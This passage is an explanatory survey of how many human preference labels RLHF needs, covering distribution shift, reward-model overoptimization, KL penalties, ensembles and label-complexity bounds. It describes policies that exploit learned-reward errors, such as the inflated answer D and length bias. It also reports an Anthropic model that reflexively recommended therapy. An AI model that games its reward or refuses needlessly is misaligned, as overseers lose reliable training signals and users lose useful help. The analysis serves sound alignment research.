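The team repeated the experiment with people, who had 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. This time DPO improved the model, though the gains soon levelled off when the KL penalty was weak. As before, revising the examples worked better. Ye and colleagues suggest that comparing the answers was still fairly easy under time pressure, so the human labels were more reliable than the simulated ones. They tested only DPO, and the results may differ with a separate reward model.

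More labels are useful even when every label is correct. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy problem with eight prompts, eight possible responses and an annotator who was never wrong. Two comparisons for each prompt still produced a poor reward model, partly because most of the responses never appeared in a comparison.

### What a human label supplies

An error only makes sense relative to what a label is supposed to get right, and projects are often unclear about this. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labellers:

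- **Extension:** labellers apply the designers' own beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Designers who think a label is wrong can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence:** labels give designers independent reasons to believe something. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive.
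- **Authority:** labellers have the standing to settle how a system should behave because of who they are. Their decision gives designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly a case of extension, where labellers copy the designers' judgments. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But their instructions asked labellers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standard. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why labellers so often disagree. Low agreement is a fault if labellers are meant to copy the designers or report a fact, but it is to be expected if they are meant to represent a divided public.

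Coyne doesn't work out when a machine may replace the labellers, but the definitions suggest an answer. For extension, a machine is good enough if it predicts the designers' judgments at least as well as hired labellers do, which the designers can check by judging a sample themselves. For evidence about facts, the machine has to be accurate, and in some fields it may be more accurate than the available people. For evidence about a community's views, it has to predict what its members would say. Someone then needs to keep asking them, because opinions change and the machine may have learned only some of them.

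Predicting a group's decisions accurately doesn't give a model the authority to make them. A perfect election forecast doesn't put anyone in office, and a machine that predicted every vote of a citizens' panel would have no standing to replace the panel. The panel could still leave most of the work to a model. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne discusses, a representative group exercises its authority by choosing the principles, and a language model applies them to individual responses.

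According to Coyne, being hired to label doesn't give anyone this authority. A group of labellers has it only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers accept their decisions. Few preference datasets come from such a group, so whether a machine could supply most of the labels that companies now buy depends on its accuracy.

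## Why a learned reward model keeps needing new labels

A reward model's accuracy depends on which responses it scores, and training the policy changes those responses. The labels cover responses that the reference policy commonly gives, but training favours whatever scores highest, including responses so rare that no labeller saw one. Using a model on a different mix of cases from the one it learned from is called distribution shift.

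### A rare error that training finds

Adding a fourth answer, D, to the three-answer example shows the problem. D is worthless, with a true reward of 0, and has a probability of 0.001, taken from answer C's. The reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives D a score of 8. The formula for the best policy multiplies D's probability by e^8, or about 2,981, before rescaling.

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference policy | Trained policy, β = 1 |
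|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.117 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.159 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.099 | 0.143 |
| D | 0 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.581 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Average learned reward | | | 0.51 | 5.09 |

During training, answer D grows from 0.1% of responses to about 58%. The average learned reward rises tenfold, but the true reward ends below its starting value. If the reward model had scored D correctly, the same training would have raised the true reward to 1.06.

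The original labels can easily fail to correct an error this large. About one in a thousand responses from the reference policy is D, so 500 comparisons would include it about once. D has a 39% chance of beating another response from the reference policy, mostly because answer A is equally worthless and very common. If D wins its only comparison, no label is evidence against a high score. A Bradley-Terry fit with a separate score for each response would then raise D's score without limit, because each increase slightly lowers the loss.

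About 58 of every 100 responses from the trained policy are D. If people compared 100 random pairs of these new responses, about 49 pairs would include D and a different response. The reward model predicts that D wins nearly all of those 49, but people would choose it in only about 14. A hundred labels on new responses would therefore reveal an error that hundreds of labels on old responses did not.

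After new labels correct the reward model's score for D, other errors remain, because a language model has far more than four possible responses and the reward model misjudges many of them. The next training run can exploit another of these errors. Good responses that the reward model scores too low are harder to find. If D were brilliant but the reward model gave it a 0, the trained policy would produce it less than once in 2,000 responses, and labellers would probably never see it.

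### Average error and the value gap

Engineers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data, so the test responses come from the same policies as the training responses. The faulty reward model in the example would score very well on such a test, because it misorders fewer than one pair in a thousand and its root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses is only 0.25.

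The value gap, written Δ, is the measure that matters for training. It is how far the best policy for the reward model falls short of the best policy for the true reward, and theorists often call it regret. In average true reward, the gap is 1.06 − 0.44 = 0.62, which is more than the whole gain from a correct reward model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) traces the mismatch between prediction error and the value gap to the exponential in the formula for the best policy. Ordinary prediction error weights each response by how common it was before training, so it almost ignores the rare responses that training makes much more common.

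The two quantities are still connected. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that

average error after training ≤ C · √L

Here L is the mean squared error on the distribution that supplied the labels, and C is a coverage coefficient. For one prompt, C is the root mean square, over the old policy's responses, of each response's new probability divided by its old one. C is 1 if the policy hasn't changed. In the example, L is 0.064 and C is 18.4, so the bound is 4.65. The reward model overrates the trained policy by 5.09 − 0.44 = 4.65, so the bound is almost exact. It is usually much looser, but is close here because the error is entirely on the answer whose probability grew most. Tang and colleagues also show that a mismatch between the labelled prompts and the prompts in use can multiply the error further.

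No training error is small enough to guarantee a small value gap. Suppose a worthless answer has probability p under the reference policy and the reward model gives it a score of log(1/p). At β = 1 the multiplier is 1/p, which cancels the answer's rarity, so the trained policy gives it about 32% of the time whatever p is. If p is one in a thousand, the score is 6.9 and the mean squared error is 0.048. If p is one in a million, the score is 13.8 and the error is only 0.0002, but the trained policy gives the worthless answer about as often. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

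Limiting the range of scores helps in principle. If all learned rewards lie within a range of width R, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(R/β), so a small enough training error guarantees a small gap. But at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, even a range of 1 allows a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, and no realistic number of labels makes the training error small enough to offset that.

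### Measuring overoptimization

The four-answer example was designed to fail, so it can't show how much harm real reward models do. Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring the true reward throughout training would have taken too many human labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated labeller and treated its scores as the true reward. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, it labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels.

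Gao and colleagues optimized against the smaller reward models using either reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With both methods, the true reward rose, peaked and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. Optimizing past that peak is called overoptimization.

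Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. Two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

- **Best-of-n:** d · (a − b·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly errors reduce the gain. With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

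Gao and colleagues found that optimizing against reward models trained on more labels produced a higher true reward and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same labels worked no better than training for one, but a single pass over four times as many labels worked substantially better. They found no clean formula linking a and b to the number of labels.

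Gao and colleagues also separated two reasons why a high score can mislead. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent random noise, choosing responses with high scores partly selects for high noise. The true reward then rises more slowly than the score but, under standard assumptions about the noise, never falls. Noise therefore can't explain the fall they observed, which they attribute mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled responses, the reward model would learn to favour length, and the policy would then write answers far longer than any that people judged.

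Real human labels show similar signs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic split their human comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with both. The scores agreed early in training but later diverged, and the second model's were lower. This check can miss errors that both reward models share, so the true divergence may have been larger.

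### What later work changed

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. The study measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers.

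The missing formula for the number of labels came in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. The highest of m random draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, because the simplified model treats every reward as independent. Real reward models do generalise from one response to similar ones, so the formula needed testing.

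For the test, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them. The highest true reward that best-of-n reached grew in proportion to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Growth in proportion to log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

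With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 38%. The KL divergence that a policy can safely use also grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of labels. The theory accounts for the 2022 finding that reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, but the experiments tested only the dependence on the number of labels, without using human labels or training a policy. More importantly, the theory assumes that earlier labels don't affect which responses are compared next. It describes the returns from collecting more labels of the same kind, which may differ from the returns from labelling a trained policy's new responses.

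### Labelling in rounds

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested their usual system, which requested comparisons throughout training, against a version that learned only from comparisons gathered at the start. In the video game Pong, the second version sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated endlessly. Early comparisons contain little information about how to win the longer rallies that a more skilled player can sustain.

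Anthropic routinely collected new labels from crowdworkers. Training tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so the researchers gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

They also tested whether the new labels helped because they were new or only because there were more of them. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. A second learned from the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 each from the early models, models that used best-of-n, and policies trained in earlier rounds. All other settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. This is the most direct evidence here that the source of the responses matters as well as the number of labels, because people provided both the training labels and the final verdicts.

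Newer rounds of comparisons are also harder for a reward model to predict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a reward model trained on all the data agreed with people on 74% of pairs from the early models, 70% from the best-of-n models and 67% from the trained policies. The researchers take this as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart.

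Labels have to cover good responses as well as bad ones. An earlier Anthropic model recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. When collecting labels on harmful requests, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses. From these labels, the reward model learned what to avoid but learned little about what an excellent answer to a sensitive question looks like. More labels of the same kind wouldn't have fixed this, and the researchers proposed asking for the best response instead.

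Other developers adopted the practice. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and Meta's Llama 2 team typically repeated the process every week. Meta started the Llama 2 project with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept training on them throughout, but it still paid for new labels in successive stages. The companies didn't publish all their data and training details, so *RLHF Workflow* (2024) provided detailed, open instructions for the same process.

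How long the rounds have to continue is less clear. Gao and colleagues extended their formula by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

so splitting the same distance into k rounds adds b·d·log k. The second round adds more than the third, and the third more than the fourth. They warn that the formula must break down at some number of rounds.

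Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment with four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied labels for 1,000 instructions per round, and the policy had 410 million parameters. After the first round, pushing the policy past a KL divergence of about 200 made its true reward collapse below zero. After four rounds, the true reward stayed positive, even when the learned reward model was trained only on the latest round's labels and so had no more labels than in the first round. This agrees with Anthropic's result that labels on new responses help more than the same number on old ones.

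Keeping the labels from every round worked best. The gains faded after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after four. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The models were very small by current standards, so the number of useful rounds may be different in practice.

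### How fine-tuned judges age

Reward models also have to score responses from newer and more capable models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges, which are language models further trained on example verdicts to compare responses in place of people. Each comparison paired a correct and an incorrect response from the same model to a mathematics problem with a known answer, so a program could determine the right verdict. Among the models that wrote the responses, the older, weaker ones solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%.

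The team trained three language models as judges, using three methods for each. All nine judges trained on the weaker models' responses were less accurate on the stronger models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Strong responses may be harder to judge, but judges trained on them did better on the same test in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so at least part of the loss came from outdated training data.

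Updating an old judge with new examples recovered most of the loss for two of the three models, so retraining from scratch was often unnecessary. Judges were also usually less accurate on questions they hadn't trained on, by as much as 10.2 points. The study needed no human work to produce the new verdicts because the answers were known. For advice or conversation, people would have to supply or at least check the verdicts, because an outdated judge can't be relied on to detect its own mistakes.

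### Stronger penalties

Engineers could strengthen the KL penalty instead of collecting new labels. In the four-answer example, raising β from 1 to 1.6 cuts answer D from 58% of responses to 9% and raises the average true reward from 0.44 to 0.76. No other β gives a much better result with this reward model. A policy that always gave answer C would earn 2, so the penalty achieves only about a sixth of the possible improvement. To find the right β, engineers would also need to measure the true reward, which for open-ended tasks usually means asking people to judge the trained policy's responses.

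Experiments disagree about how useful the KL penalty is. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. The true reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized quickly at any learning rate above 10^−7 when training rewarded varied responses instead of closeness to a reference policy. Training with a KL penalty remained stable at 10^−6. The penalty seems to help keep training stable, even if it doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

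In theory, a KL penalty can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose the original model has a 1/t² chance of scoring above t. A policy that raises this chance to 10/t gains at least about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the original model is 0.08 at t = 1,000 and 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore get an enormous score while almost all its responses, and so its usefulness, stay the same.

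The same paper proves that the penalty does work if extreme errors are sufficiently rare and independent of the true reward. The two reward models it tested appeared to meet the first condition. Even a response optimized to get an undeservedly high score from one of them was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The second condition is doubtful because errors often depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain RLHF's success so far.

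A different penalty can fit the problem better. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes using the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of the change in each response's probability rather than its logarithm. In the four-answer example, the move towards D has a KL divergence of 3.5 but a chi-squared divergence of 337. The square of the coverage coefficient, C², is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so the penalty grows with the possible error. Its strength still needs careful balancing, because too weak a penalty permits overoptimization and too strong a penalty prevents useful changes.

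If answer D were as good as its score, the best policy at β = 1 would earn 5.09 on average, and a penalty strong enough to suppress D would remove most of that reward. The existing labels can't show whether an answer is brilliant or worthless if they include neither kind. A penalty makes the policy avoid both kinds, but a few new comparisons would show which kind D is.

### Ensembles and larger reward models

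An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are combined. If the models learned from different samples of the labels or started from different random settings, they may give different scores to responses that the labels don't cover. Suppose five of them give answer D scores of 8, 3, 1, 0 and −2. Their average is 2, which would limit D to about 0.3% of responses at β = 1. Using the lowest score is more cautious and makes D rarer still, but it also penalises good responses that are unfamiliar. Neither method corrects a mistake that all five models share, such as a preference for length.

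Wolf and colleagues tried both methods, combining one reward model from each round. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging was not significantly better than using the latest model alone, and training one model on all the labels worked better. With 160 million parameters, both methods improved substantially and by the fourth round came close to the model trained on all the labels. But each model in the ensemble had learned from a new round of labels, so the experiment doesn't show that an ensemble can replace new rounds.

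Larger reward models are consistently harder to exploit. Anthropic found this with human labels, and Gao and colleagues found that the constant b, which governs the fall in true reward, shrank steadily as the reward model grew. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with equal test losses hold up equally well under optimization, whether the losses come from model size or from more labels. To some extent, then, developers can use a larger reward model instead of collecting more labels.

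Larger models still needed labels in all of these experiments. Both larger and smaller reward models needed roughly 2,000 comparisons before they learned much, though the larger ones generally improved faster with each comparison after that. In the 2026 experiments by Aouad and colleagues, more labels still raised the achievable true reward at all three model sizes.

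## How many labels it takes to learn a reward

A project with no reward model has to get all its information about the true reward from labels. Suppose engineers have a single pair of answers and want to know how often people prefer the first. If n people each give one label, the share who choose the first answer has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n, and about 95% of the time it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Setting 1.96 × 0.5/√n equal to the desired margin δ gives

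n = 0.96 / δ²

A margin of error of five percentage points therefore takes 384 labels, and a margin of one point takes about 9,600. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed. Most theoretical results on learning a reward include some form of this inverse-square law.

The 384 labels estimate the win rate to within five percentage points. When people split evenly, the logistic function has a slope of 1/4, so five percentage points correspond to 0.2 units of reward, and the labels also estimate the difference between the two rewards to within 0.2.

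No project could repeat this for every pair of possible responses. Judgments of some responses have to carry over to others, so theorists assume that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions. One simple class is the set of all weighted sums of ten features, such as accuracy and length. Once labels have fixed the ten weights, a program can score any response, even one that nobody has judged.

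### Asking only when the candidates disagree

Besides proving that choices can leave the best policy undetermined, Wang and colleagues describe a way to decide when a question is worth a person's time. They count query complexity, which is the number of human labels, separately from the number of responses generated. Their preference-to-reward interface is a program that sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the people. It starts with a class of candidate reward functions and one baseline response from a random policy. Each time the algorithm requests the reward of a response, the interface works through these steps:

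1. If it has scored the response before, it returns the same score.
2. Otherwise, it computes how far above or below the baseline each remaining candidate puts the response. If all the candidates agree to within a tolerance g, it returns one of their values and asks nobody.
3. If they disagree by more than that, people compare the response with the baseline many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference, so that 88% becomes 2, for example. It then discards every candidate that fits the answers so far too poorly.

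Suppose the candidate rewards depend on only two features, accuracy and brevity, with unknown weights. The candidates assign different rewards to a response that differs from the baseline only in accuracy, so people judge it, and their answers determine the weight on accuracy. Their judgments of a second response determine the weight on brevity. The remaining candidates then assign the same reward to every response, so the interface requests no more judgments.

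The theorem states that, up to constants and logarithms, the method needs at most

d² / (α² · g²)

labels. Here d is the complexity of the reward class, α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences, and g is the largest reward error at which the reinforcement learning algorithm still finds a nearly optimal policy. The measure of complexity is the eluder dimension, roughly the longest series of questions in which the earlier answers never settle the next one. For weighted sums it is about the number of features. It appears squared because people have to judge about d different responses, and because the errors in those d answers add up, so each answer needs about d times as many comparisons.

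The formula for the number of labels doesn't include the number of responses used in reinforcement learning. Once the candidate rewards agree, the policy can train on another billion responses without new labels. If people judged every response instead, the number of labels would grow with the number of responses, and training would have to wait for each judgment.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a small number of labels. In the paper's simplest example, the environment has few enough situations and actions to list them all. With 100 situation-action pairs and 10 steps per run, the bound on labels is at least ten times the bound on training runs, even before dividing by α². The number of labels also depends on the tolerance g. Wang and colleagues show that any algorithm can be made to tolerate reward errors of about 1/N, where N is the number of samples it uses, but with that tolerance the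 number of labels in the formula grows with N². It is independent of N only if the algorithm tolerates larger errors, as many standard ones do.

### Labels as a share of training

In *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024), Du, Winnicki and colleagues reach a related result for an algorithm that works in phases. In each phase, people compare M pairs, and the algorithm refits the reward. It then improves the policy against that fixed reward over T rounds, using about M fresh samples in each round. The ratio of labels to total samples is therefore about 1/T. Du and colleagues offer this ratio as an explanation for Christiano and colleagues' finding that feedback on less than 1% of a system's behaviour was enough.

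Even when human labels are a small share of the total, many may be needed. Du and colleagues tested the algorithm in a toy environment with 22 situations and 5 actions, using 30 phases of 2,500 comparisons. Raising T from 50 to 200 cut the ratio from 2% to 0.5%, but the number of labels stayed at 75,000, or nearly 700 for each combination of situation and action. Their theorem also gives a less favourable rate than the inverse-square law. Its bound on the part of the value gap caused by reward errors shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels. Because this is an upper bound, the number of labels actually needed may be lower.

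When an algorithm learns a reward function, the number of labels it needs does not have to grow with the amount of training. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, present an algorithm that skips this step and asks people which of two batches of M runs is better on average. It requests one judgment for every 2M runs at the step it is learning, so the number of labels grows in proportion to that part of training. The algorithm avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but people have to look at whole batches, and their judgments don't give a program a way to score new runs.

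### Coverage and fresh responses

The interface chooses its questions during training. If all the labels are instead for responses from the reference policy, their usefulness depends on coverage. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) measure coverage with a coefficient C. For each feature or combination of features, they divide its variance in the best policy's responses by its variance in the reference policy's responses, and C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the best policy cites a source in half its responses and the reference policy does so in one response in a thousand. The variances are 0.25 and about 0.001, so C is at least about 250.

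For offline learning, Kim and colleagues prove that in the worst case any method needs on the order of

C / ε²

labels, where ε is the acceptable error in the policy's parameters. If people instead judge fresh responses from the current policy after each update, DPO needs on the order of

max{ B²/ε², C · log(B/ε) }

labels, where B limits how far the best policy's parameters can be from those of the reference policy. In the example, B is about 7. With ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants, the formulas give 25,000 labels offline and 4,900 with fresh responses. If the reference policy cites a source only once in a million responses, C is about 250,000 and B about 14, and the formulas give 25 million and 1.2 million.

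Both approaches need roughly C labels before they learn much, because citations have to appear in the pairs that people compare. After the first batch, the new policy cites sources more often, so its fresh responses give the next batch more pairs that show whether people like citations. Offline learning can't improve its coverage this way, so poor coverage increases the number of labels it needs at every level of precision. Under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, the same analysis implies that batches should be large at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters, and smaller in between.

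Poor coverage can also cause a policy trained in the usual way, on the best-fitting reward, to fail even though the fit itself converges. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved this in 2023, according to Aouad and colleagues' review of earlier work. A pessimistic version, which lowers the rewards that the data leave uncertain, succeeds if the coverage is adequate.

Fresh responses may bring even faster improvement when the objective includes the KL penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, for a method that makes no special effort to explore, the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than log T, compared with √T in earlier work. The average shortfall then falls almost in proportion to 1/T, so halving it takes about twice as many labels, rather than the four times suggested by the inverse-square law.

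The two results are consistent because they measure different things. In the derivation of the best policy, the shortfall in the training objective was β · KL( π ‖ π* ). For small reward errors, this is about the variance of the errors divided by 2β. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the errors, which divides the shortfall by four. But the approximation holds only when the errors are smaller than β. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, estimating the reward difference between just two evenly matched responses that precisely would take about 38,000 labels.

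### When one answer is much better

Comparisons contain little information about the size of a large difference, because nearly everyone makes the same choice. The table extends the calculation for a single pair to larger gaps. For a gap z, the number of labels needed is 3.84 divided by the product of the logistic function's slope at z and the square of the margin.

| Reward gap | Share choosing the better answer | Labels to measure the gap to within 0.2 |
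|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better answer) | 384 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2,100,000 |

Each extra unit of reward eventually multiplies the number of labels needed by e, about 2.7. Many theoretical bounds therefore contain a factor that is exponential in the reward range. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, this factor is 1/α², which is more pessimistic than the 1/α in the table. The table's factor is smaller because comparisons with a near-certain outcome are also less noisy. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) has a similar constant, which can grow exponentially with the size of the features and their weights.

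*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the choice of which responses to compare. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 10 and 8 and the baseline has 0. People prefer the baseline to the first answer about once in 22,000 comparisons and to the second about once in 3,000, so telling the two answers apart by comparing each with the baseline would take many thousands of labels. In a direct comparison, 88% of people choose the first, and a few dozen labels are enough. The preference-to-reward interface has this weakness because it compares every response with one fixed baseline from a random policy.

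The algorithm of Chen and colleagues starts with the reference policy as the opponent, trains a policy that people would prefer to it, makes that policy the next opponent, and repeats this about R times, where R is the reward range. Each stage needs to raise the reward by only a constant amount. The resulting bound on the number of labels is proportional to R⁷/ε², without an exponential factor.

A seventh power is still very large. Leaving out constants, R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21, and smaller than e^(2R) only when R is above about 7. The proof also assumes that the probability of each preference is a weighted sum of known features. Better matched opponents may therefore matter more in practice than the bound. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and a reward model in place of people, policies trained for three rounds on pairs of their own responses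 beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% when one response in each pair came from the starting model. On held-out prompts, the full algorithm had a win rate of 73.3%, only slightly higher than the 72.4% for ordinary repeated DPO.

Matching opponents doesn't solve the problem if the algorithm compares the wrong responses. Several recent methods use optimism, which means acting as if uncertain responses were as good as the labels allow. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, construct a case with three answers, one of which is better than the other two. If the first round misses the good answer, one such method treats the other two as potentially far better and keeps comparing them with each other, which provides no information about the good answer. With a probability of at least 16%, this continues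 for e^(R/β)/2 rounds. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is more than 240 million rounds.

Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and also measure uncertainty relative to the previous policy. Their bound has no exponential factor, but it improves more slowly with the number of rounds. Halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many labels when β is close to zero and eight times as many when β is 1. They conjecture that some slowdown is unavoidable. Their proof covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, so the exponential factor has so far been removed only in some idealised settings.

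### Measured learning curves

Theoretical bounds show how the number of labels needed scales, but their unknown constants make them useless for planning how many to collect. Measured learning curves are more practical, though accuracy on human labels is hard to interpret because people disagree, which keeps the maximum below 100%. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers were equally contested, that rate would mean about 84% of people favoured the more popular answer in each pair, so even a perfect model would match only about 84% of individual choices.

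*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained OPT-125M, a very small language model, on increasing shares of a dataset in which people compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. It then tested how often the model picked the response people had preferred. Average accuracy was 60.4% with a tenth of the data, 63.1% with a fifth, 65.6% with two fifths and 64.9% with half. Guessing would score 50%, so the first tenth of the data produced about two thirds of the largest gain over guessing. The paper's other experiments used 30% of the data as a compromise between cost and performance. A model this small may level off sooner than a larger one would.

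*ResponseRank* (2025) reports a curve that flattens later. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 33.2% with a tenth of the training data and 52.6% with all of it. These scores aren't comparable with the accuracies above. Increasing the data from 10% to 20% added 4.5 points, from 20% to 40% added 5.7, and from 40% to 80% added 8.2, but the last fifth added only 1.0. With half the data, a version that also learned from how much labellers agreed scored 49.5%, about the same as the ordinary model with 70% to 80%. But measuring agreement takes several judgments of each pair, so the saving in labels may be smaller than the saving in pairs.

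Under the inverse-square law, four times as many labels halve the errors in the rewards, but accuracy improves only on pairs whose rewards differ by less than the error. The curve of accuracy against number of labels will therefore have a different shape for a dataset of close calls than for one where most choices are obvious.

The longest recent curve comes from Aouad and colleagues, but it measures the gain in true reward and uses labels from a reward model. They added labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. InstructGPT's comparisons covered 33,000 prompts. Concentrating comparisons on so few prompts is unusual and may explain part of the slow growth they measured, so using their curve to set a labelling budget would be risky.

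The number of pairs can also be a poor guide to how useful a dataset is. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers trained a separate reward model on nearly every popular public preference dataset, and another on all of them combined. None did better than a model trained on the team's own curated mixture. They conclude that simply adding more pairs doesn't keep improving a reward model.

### Assumptions that real labelling breaks

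Nearly all the theorems assume that the reward is realizable, meaning that the true reward is in the class of candidates. If people enjoy humour and no candidate includes it, the candidates can all give a joke the same wrong score. The preference-to-reward interface would then return that score without asking anyone. Kim and colleagues note that their results still hold under this kind of mismatch with an added error, but more labels wouldn't remove that error. A richer class makes a mismatch less likely, but it has a larger d, and the bound on labels grows with d².

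The Bradley-Terry formula underestimates large reward gaps when labelers make some choices at random. If 10% of choices are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a much worse answer still wins about 5% of the time. An engineer who ignores the random choices would estimate a true gap of 5 as 2.8 and a true gap of 10 as 2.9. Collecting more labels would not correct this, because the random choices change the win rate itself.

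The proofs also treat repeated judgments as independent. A person who compares the same pair twice in a row will probably repeat the first answer, so the repeats that the interface requires would have to come from different people, whose tastes may differ. Wang and colleagues prove that asking people to rank K responses can cut the number of questions by a factor of up to K. But they doubt this would work in practice, because one person would have to rank several copies of the same two responses as if each pair were new.

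How well people fit the formula also depends on how they learn the task. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers first taught people a reward function so they knew what their choices should reflect. Training people to compare behaviour in a particular way changed how well a given preference model described their choices. Better instructions could therefore make the model's assumptions more accurate, although the researchers acknowledge that the training may also have improved people's understanding of the reward.

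Some preferences fit no reward function. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, then A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 that found such cycles in human choices. For these cases, they aim for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If the three majorities are equally large, this policy gives each answer a third of the time.

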